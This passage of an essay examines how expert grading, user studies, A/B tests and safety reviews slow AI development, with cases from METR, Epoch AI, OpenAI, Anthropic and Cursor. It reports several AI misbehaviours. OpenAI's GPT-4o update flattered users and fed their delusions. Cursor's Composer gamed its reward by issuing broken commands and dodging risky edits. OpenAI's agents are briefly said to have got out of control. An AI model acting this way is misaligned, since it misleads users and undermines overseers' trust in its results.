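| PaperBench | 20 rubrics, several weeks each | About 1,200 hours for three attempts per paper; none with the automated judge |
| GDPval (220 public tasks) | About 1,500 hours doing the tasks, plus reviews | 2,000 to 3,600 hours; none with an automated grader |

These hours are expensive, but a developer can spread them over many people. If 100 experts shared the 1,980 GDPval comparisons, each would have about 20 to do, at most a week's work. Several experts could also split the grading of one PaperBench attempt, because each requirement should take less than 15 minutes to check. Finding the experts is harder. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write GDPval tasks, and Starace and colleagues struggled to train others to write good enough rubrics.

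Assessment time also limits how much a strong model can save its users. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who asks a model to do a task once, checks the result, and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times faster than an expert, and won 39% of comparisons. The formula adds 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the expert's review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed tasks. The total is about 360 minutes, 1.12 times faster than an expert working unaided. If the model won every comparison, each task would still take about 113 minutes, a speed-up of 3.6 times. As in Amdahl's law, the step that isn't automated limits the overall speed-up, though Patwardhan and colleagues expect that experts would review faster with practice. Their estimate also leaves out the review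 that human work normally gets.

### How well do automated graders agree with experts?

In tests on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Random guessing would agree with experts 50% of the time, so the grader's margin above chance was about three-quarters of the experts' margin.

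An automated grader can make up for random errors by grading more comparisons. Suppose a company has a new training recipe, and experts would prefer the new model's work 55% of the time. The company would need about 780 expert comparisons, or 1,400 hours of grading, to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. An automated grader that matches an expert's verdict 66% of the time would pick the new model only 51.6% of the time, if its errors were random. The company would then need about 7,700 comparisons, but enough copies of the grader could finish them in an afternoon.

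More comparisons won't correct a grader's bias, however. The GDPval grader, which ran on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. OpenAI's researchers would therefore have had most reason to distrust the grader on the comparisons that mattered most to them, those between their own best models. Experts also agreed with one another less often about stronger models, much as Meta's labelling got harder when its chat model improved.

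For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues compared grades from automated judges with human grades on partial replications of five papers. The judge they chose used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and matched the human verdict on 83% of requirements at about $66 per attempt. A judge using the larger o1 matched on 84% but cost $830 per attempt.

Even an error rate of 17% distorts a score. If the judge is equally likely to err on requirements that an attempt meets and on those it doesn't, an attempt that deserves 20% would get about 30%, and one that deserves 80% would get about 70%. The better attempt still scores higher, so the judge can help a developer choose between two models, but it would be less suitable for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

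The human work that went into these tests is still useful, even though the published scores are out of date. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, uses GDPval's tasks and its experts' finished work, but with a small Gemini model as the judge. Patwardhan and colleagues had called their own automated grader an imperfect substitute and still recommended experts. On PaperBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main 2025 experiment, at 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, and o1 scored 27%. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

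Expert judgement can still change how capable current models appear. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### Timing people on long tasks

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, needs experts to do tasks but not to grade them. METR gives agents software and research tasks that a program can score, and rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR therefore has to time people doing the tasks, and these timings are called human baselines.

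emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains that, for its original tasks, METR paid skilled people extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Longer tasks are much harder to time. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five of those 31 had measured human times, compared with six of the earlier 14, and METR used estimates for the other 26.

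If METR added 30 tasks of 40 hours each and wanted three people to try each one, it would need 90 attempts, or 3,600 hours of work. Twenty experts working 40 hours a week would complete 80 attempts in four weeks and the last ten in a fifth. Ninety experts could finish in one week, but adding more would not shorten that, because each attempt takes one person a week.

The minimum time needed for measurement grows with the models' abilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for another 14 months, the longest tasks models could complete would take a person about 600 hours. Timing one person working full-time on one such task would take about as long as the models needed to double the length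 of task they can complete.

METR can avoid some of this delay by starting early, since the time people take to complete a task can be reused to evaluate every later model, and it has been trying to do so. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that models could already complete many of the existing tasks and that METR was building longer ones. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) again stressed the need for longer tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Faisal, METR's updated suite includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

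Using estimates lets METR publish sooner but makes its results somewhat less accurate. If it consistently estimated that long tasks take people twice as long as they really do, a strong model's time horizon would look roughly twice as long. At the current pace, METR would be reporting that ability less than four months too early. METR's uncertainty ranges don't include errors in the human times, because it calculates them by varying the tasks and the model's attempts. Even without those errors, the range can be wide. In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few tasks to find the limit of its ability.

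Measured times also have problems. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports METR's view that its participants had poor incentives to complete long tasks. Leaving out failed attempts also tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. Paying more people to work on a task for a week would therefore improve the measurement only if METR found people with the right skills and gave them a reason to finish.

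### Results that arrive after newer models

A randomised trial of AI help in a biology laboratory shows how long human testing can take. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help novices acquire dangerous skills. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave one group access to AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both groups worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks related to making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, about 22,600 hours in all.

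Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The AI group did somewhat better on some intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were compatible with anything from a reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence.

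The trial's results were published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. The trial had started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when they came out. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and was releasing Opus 4.6. On METR's software tasks, the time horizon was 101 minutes for Opus 4 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, seven times as long. Performance on software tasks is weak evidence about laboratory work, but a trial of mid-2025 models could not show how much the models of February 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

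Agents could probably shorten the six months between the last session and publication, much of which presumably went on analysis, writing and review. They could do less to shorten the eight weeks in the laboratory. More participants would have given a clearer answer, but the cells would have taken just as long to grow.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced a shortage of suitable graders in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They wanted to know whether agents could answer an open research question, which can't be graded with an answer key or a fixed score. Ordinary peer review was too unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that are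 accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so AI agents couldn't look up the answers. The team gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the topic best, then graded the agents' papers.

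Both authors rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without human help. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had not expected this. But the agents gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol ended with similar failures. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question, so they may have been biased. But the faults they described were basic, and AI reviewers found many of them too.

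Each review took experts days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. A company that used this method on a large scale would soon run short of experts. If each review took two days, 100 agents that each finished a paper a week would keep 40 experts busy full-time.

AI reviewers might do the initial screening. In this experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Since neither paper deserved acceptance, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Testing that would require both good and bad papers, as judged by experts.

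### When the experts' own tests are wrong

Experts also make mistakes when they write tests, and finding those mistakes takes more expert time. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but held back corrected scores until people had checked them. The corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru.

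Epoch AI had completed the main collection in February 2025, so faulty problems stayed in use for more than 15 months. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, a perfect model could have scored no more than about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Developers could therefore usually have relied on the old version to choose the better of two models, but it would have made them too pessimistic about how far AI was from solving research mathematics.

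The errors suggest what a developer risks by rushing expert work, though Epoch AI has not blamed them on haste. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so checking all 350 from scratch at eight hours each would take 2,800 hours. Developers who want to publish a hard test quickly will be tempted to check less.

AI can do part of this checking, as the review of FrontierMath showed. In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the expert grader entirely. Epoch AI now also tests models on unsolved problems and links to solutions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

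### Do developers wait for the results?

Slow expert grading mostly doesn't hold up model releases or research. Companies released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 while the biology trial was still running, and they reported FrontierMath scores for more than a year before anyone corrected the test. METR published time horizons based on estimates because the measured times weren't ready. The delays usually leave developers and everyone else knowing less about the models than they otherwise would.

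That ignorance can still slow progress, because developers may spend computing power on the wrong things. Suppose a company must choose between two training recipes for a three-month run, and the better recipe improves legal writing in ways that only lawyers would notice. 100 lawyers could make the 780 comparisons from the earlier example in about two working days. If the company relies on a biased automated grader to save those two days, it may pick the worse recipe and lose much of the run's value.

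As with decisions about compute, waiting for expert grades matters much more for small experiments. An agent that tests a new idea every two hours has to rely on an automated grader, with experts checking a sample afterwards, or stick to problems that a program can score. This may steer automated research towards whatever is easy to measure. The successes that Kirgis and colleagues list, including those of Karpathy's agent and Anthropic's automated researchers, mostly come from tasks with a clear score. They don't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research instead. The more it does, the more expert grading limits the speed of automated research.

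Slow expert work can also delay the next step when that step cannot start without it. For example, a training run may need experts' rubrics for its reward, or a company may have committed to a test before releasing a model. If that test is an eight-week laboratory trial, the release has to wait at least eight weeks, unless the company can start the trial before the model is finished.

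## How slow are user studies and feedback from deployed products?

Lawyers can grade the quality of a model's memos, but their grades don't show whether people will still use the model in a month, come to trust it too much, or finish their own work sooner. A developer can learn these things only from people who use the model for their own purposes. Some of the answers take as long to get as the period of use being studied, so it takes a month to find out whether people still use the model after a month.

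The quickest feedback comes from users reacting to a single answer. A ChatGPT user can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers. On a public arena site, a visitor types a question and votes for one of two answers from unnamed models, and the site ranks the models by their wins. As with expert comparisons, about 780 votes are usually enough to show that a new model is better than its predecessor if it wins 55% of the time, but about 20,000 are needed if it wins 51%. Unlike paid labellers, these users ask their own questions and follow no guidelines, but they also judge an answer right after reading it.

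Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a set period, so four-week retention takes at least four weeks to measure. An interview may last only an hour, but the interviewer first has to find suitable people and give them time to use the product. Controlled studies, which give some people a tool and withhold it from others, usually take longest. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took nearly eight months from its first session to publication.

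### The size and length of an A/B test

A company that wants to know whether a new version changes what users do can run an A/B test. Suppose a share p of users come back the next day, and the company wants to detect a change of d in that share. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a rule of thumb that works out, for a yes-or-no outcome like this, as

users per group ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

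The 16 depends on how sure the company wants to be. Companies usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve, and 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, which *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) rounds up to 16.

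If half of users come back, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 16 × 0.25/0.0001 = 40,000 users in each group. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many users. The table compares a small product that can enrol 10,000 new users a day with one that has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025. It assumes the larger company puts a tenth of its users in the test and that they arrive evenly over the week.

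| Difference to detect (p = 0.5) | Users per group | Time to enrol, small product | Time to enrol, 500 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 8 hours | Under a minute |
| 1 point | 40,000 | 8 days | 16 minutes |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 | 32 days | About an hour |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 | More than 2 years | 27 hours |

The large company avoids almost all the enrolment time, but it still has to wait for the effect to appear. People may enjoy a chattier assistant for a week and then tire of it. If that takes four weeks to show up in their behaviour, the test takes four weeks whether it has 80,000 users or 50 million. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) therefore treats length and size as separate choices, and notes that some experiments last weeks or months. Experimenters may not know the right length in advance. If the effect is still growing or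 shrinking when a test is due to end, ExP Platform's *Tools for Online Experimentation* advises that they may need to extend the test to estimate where the effect will settle.

A product this large rarely lacks the users to run many tests at once. At 80,000 users per test, 500 million users are enough for 6,250 separate tests at the same time. But if agents proposed 1,000 changes that had no effect, about 25 would still look like significant improvements by chance. Retesting those 25 on new users would leave about one false positive but double the wait.

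### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it within days, even though the company had a large user base and had seen good results, including from an A/B test. In less than a year OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked model updates. Automated tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and safety tests could block a launch. If the model still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use.

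The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

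The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried more about the change in its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but no launch test measured either. It had to choose between the good results and a few testers' unease, and it launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

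The rest happened quickly:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the release, and completed it on Friday.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff watched early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted.
- **Late Sunday night:** OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm.
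- **Monday 28 April:** It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback started three days after the release was complete and finished a day later. OpenAI published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), and the longer account on 2 May.

More users in the A/B test would probably not have prevented this. The people who tried the model liked it, so a larger sample would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer. According to the first explanation, OpenAI paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so a longer test might have helped. But according to the second, the A/B tests lacked the right measures, so a longer test could have failed too.

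Within a weekend, the full release revealed a fault that the small test had missed, but it also exposed everyone to that fault. VentureBeat mentions widespread reports that the model flattered users and supported their delusions. With so many people using the model, some were bound to describe the fault in words, which a thumbs-up can't do.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also planned to add a sycophancy test, give more weight to testers' impressions, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch in an "alpha" phase. The sycophancy test should add almost no delay, because it can run automatically. The alpha phase takes calendar time, though OpenAI did not say how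 much. A two-week alpha phase that could not overlap with other work would make a ten-week cycle a fifth longer.

### Studies that outlast the tools

Ratings and A/B tests show whether people like a product and keep using it. For automated research, it matters more whether the product makes them more productive, and people are poor judges of that.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of how AI affects programmers' productivity, which they ran for METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Each programmer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI, and only then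 learned whether AI had been randomly allowed or forbidden for that task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each of the 246 tasks took.

| Who | Effect of AI on the time tasks take |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
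| Programmers' prediction | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The programmers had used the tools for months and still misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. The measured slowdown was uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39% more time. The programmers also worked on code they knew very well, where AI had least to add. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help.

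At two hours a task, the trial took about 490 hours of programming, but it ran for several months because the programmers were doing real work on their own projects. Becker and colleagues reported the results in July 2025, when better tools were already arriving. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the result might be valid at the time, but that it would be a mistake to still cite it three months later.

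METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks and the new ones 4% less, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a speed-up of about 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

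After talking to participants, METR considers its own figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. Some participants ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that the true gain was probably larger than it had measured.

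A trial like this needs people who will work without the tool, and they become harder to find as the tool improves. METR has since tried faster methods. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of agent sessions that seven of its staff had produced in January, and published the results on 17 February. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each piece of work without AI. The estimated times were 1.5 to 13 times as long as staff had actually spent, depending on the person.

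METR treats these as soft upper limits. The staff's own estimates were lower, and some of the work would not have been worth doing without AI. In one check of eight code changes, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time. The figures also cover only part of the working day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and at normal speed for the other four gets 2.5 times as much done over the day.

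METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May (METR, 2026). At the median, respondents said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The survey covered different people doing different work, but it relies on people's impressions, which the trial showed can be unreliable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

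By autumn 2026 METR was measuring acceleration inside Anthropic without a trial. It examined internal data for 11 weeks and published its assessment a week later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence and noted that an individual's gain is not the same as a company's. METR's main estimate, that the pace had doubled, relied heavily on benchmark scores instead. This method is quick enough to keep up with new tools, but it measures how fast models improve on tasks that are easy to check, which METR warns could overstate real progress.

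### Training on live users

Cursor, which makes the editor that most of METR's programmers used, has found a way to learn from users within hours. Its coding model, Composer, works inside the editor, so the company can see what happens to each suggestion. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop of five steps:

1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens (pieces of text) of interaction.
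2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the model.
4. Automatic tests check that the new version hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If it passes, the new version goes out to users.

The loop takes about five hours. The feedback therefore concerns the current model or one very close to it, unlike preference labels that took weeks to collect, so speed makes the training better as well as faster. In A/B tests, Composer's suggested changes were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Detecting gains this small takes many users. If one user in ten sent a dissatisfied reply, a test would need about 147,000 users in each group to reliably detect a 3.13% fall in that share.

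Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor used to discard any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Staff noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and rewrote the reward.

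Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get things done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. The reward for OpenAI's update failed to capture what users wanted. Users had given a thumbs-up to agreeable answers, and the model learned to be agreeable. Coding offers some protection, because a user who likes a flattering suggestion will still delete it if the program doesn't work.

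A five-hour loop can only use reactions that arrive within a few hours. Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect responses to slow as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours or less often, though each response will then concern a complete piece of work. Slower effects are even harder to learn from. If Composer's suggestions made code difficult to maintain four weeks later, Cursor could have released 134 newer versions by then, and it would be very hard to work out which version was responsible.

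### Simulated users and replayed conversations

A developer can avoid waiting for users by having a model simulate them before a new version is released. If a simulated conversation took five minutes and the developer ran 1,000 at once, it could have 10,000 conversations within an hour. Jackson and colleagues call the research on simulated users promising, but say that simulating users unavoidably introduces error, because a person is much harder to simulate than the computer they are using.

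Even a perfect imitation of users' ratings would not have revealed the problem with OpenAI's flattering model, since it would have rated the model as highly as real users did. Simulated users are more useful for provoking faults that a developer already knows to look for. For example, a company could have a simulated user describe a grandiose plan or a growing suspicion of its family, and have a grader record whether the model encourages it. But a simulated user can't show what a person would do after a month of such conversations unless its makers already know how those conversations change people.

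A developer can test a new model on real users' questions by replaying old conversations. The developer cuts off a stored conversation before one of the old model's answers and asks the new model to continue. A grader then compares the new answer with the original. Anthropic used much the same method to compare its models' research choices with people's. Thousands of replays can run overnight. OpenAI could have used them in April 2025 to find that the new GPT-4o flattered people more than the old one, if it had told the grader to look for flattery.

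Replays work for only one answer at a time, because the user's next stored message responds to what the old model wrote. To continue, the developer needs a simulated user. Stored conversations are also limited to what people asked the old model to do. METR notes the same limit in its agent records, because people mostly use AI on tasks where they expect it to succeed. If a new model can do a week's work unaided, few of the old conversations will contain a request for that much work.

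Users also notice some qualities that developers can't yet measure offline. Cursor says that a model's communication style and how much effort it puts into a task matter in real use but that existing benchmarks capture them poorly. Developers can build offline tests for such qualities only after users have shown them what to look for, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

### What has to wait

With enough users, a developer can collect people's reactions to single answers, such as ratings, votes and side-by-side choices, in hours. Automatic tests can check for known faults just as quickly, and agents can speed up the write-up of slower studies.

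People need time to form a habit, lose a skill, grow dependent on a chatbot, or discover that code they accepted in March is hard to change in June, and more users and better agents can't shorten that time. This limits how quickly researchers can finish retention studies, long A/B tests, productivity trials, and interviews about these changes. Productivity trials may also become impossible to run properly if nobody will work without AI.

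Development can continue during these waits. A company can release a new version to most users and keep a small group on the old one for several months as a comparison. The results come too late to prevent harm from that release but may still improve a later one. A four-week study finishes before the next update if the company updates every ten weeks, but if it updates every two weeks, it will have released two more versions by then and may have lost interest in the one it was testing.

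The feedback that matters most for the speed of AI research comes from AI companies' own staff, who are also the easiest users to reach. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff got their latest productivity gains from models the company had not released. Staff can report a fault the same day and start using the next model without waiting for a public A/B test to finish. Their quick reports can help fix a model, but METR's trial is a reason to distrust their estimates of how much it speeds them up.

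## How long do safety reviews take, and what happens when they stop work?

An AI company's staff can start using a new model well before the public does, if the company's safety framework allows it. The framework can say that a model must pass a review before it trains further, before staff use it in their own work, or before the company releases it. A wait at release mostly delays customers, while a wait at either of the earlier points also delays the research that the model would have helped with.

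### Anthropic's reports follow the calendar

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing its models' dangers, the protections in place and the reasons for continuing. Anthropic's specialists draft the report and other staff look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it and decide on any development or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

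Reports published on a fixed schedule rarely delay work. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a risk analysis. For a model that only staff use, it has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before the analysis appears, although the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the relevant decisions.

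Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic can't yet match them. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider pausing".

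Earlier versions of the policy went further, implying that Anthropic would stop training and releasing models if it couldn't keep their risks acceptable, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic removed that language in February 2026. The earlier policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have stopped work in practice. The same revision introduced the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only staff use.

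Schedule pressure can loosen a review requirement, as an early episode at Anthropic shows. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its first policy required a round of tests every three months, and that in the policy's first year it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. That interval was modest in 2024, but on the recent trend that Faisal relayed, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so it would roughly triple between two reports six months apart.

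### OpenAI's gates are mostly new

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, has a level called Critical for the most dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identifies Astra as the first model at that level and says that such models need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had therefore never had to apply the development requirement before August 2026.

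OpenAI later introduced rules for other internal work. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, applies to released models and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may look at these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

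| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors | Safeguards for Critical models; since September 2026, a stated aim of written safety evidence before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues |
| Before internal use | No general gate; risk analysis up to 30 days after a finding of greater risk | Safety review |
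| Before release | Risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | Safety review |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | The company, with possible review by the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |

In 2026, Anthropic removed a conditional promise to stop training, while OpenAI added reviews to its development process after finding that its agents had got out of control.

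### How long an outside review takes

Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. The one review with a published timetable took longer and covered only part of a report. That review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

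| Date in 2026 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0 | Anthropic shared non-public evidence and the review began |
| 25 March | 19 | METR sent a draft list of disagreements |
| 14 April | 39 | METR sent a draft review |
| 27 April | 52 | METR sent two final versions |
| 8 May | 63 | METR published |

Much of the evidence was quick to collect. Because Claude had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", which covered anything from no chance to nearly even odds. Five people initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic spoke to them, four accepted the lowest option, and the fifth never answered the question directly.

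METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report's evidence did not adequately show this. It based its agreement largely on information from outside the report, including its own tests and Opus 4.6's months on the market without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. A review before release would not have had those months of public use as evidence. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, so a review that held up the release might well have taken longer than 52 days.

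METR's review did not delay any release. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover, appeared while METR was still working. METR also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, since progress could speed up enormously even if people still set the direction of research.

METR reviewed another Anthropic document faster. Anthropic issued a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 11 February and sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published its review on 12 March, 29 days after the original report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window. This was a pilot exercise, and no release depended on it.

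Suppose a company had to wait 52 days for an outside review after finishing each model, and the rest of its cycle took ten weeks, for a total of 122 days. If agents did the ten weeks of work ten times faster, the cycle would still take 59 days, about half as long. With a 30-day review, the same change would make the cycle 2.7 times faster. The company could avoid most of the wait by giving reviewers an earlier version of the model while it finished the final one, but the reviewers would then have to judge whether the late changes mattered.

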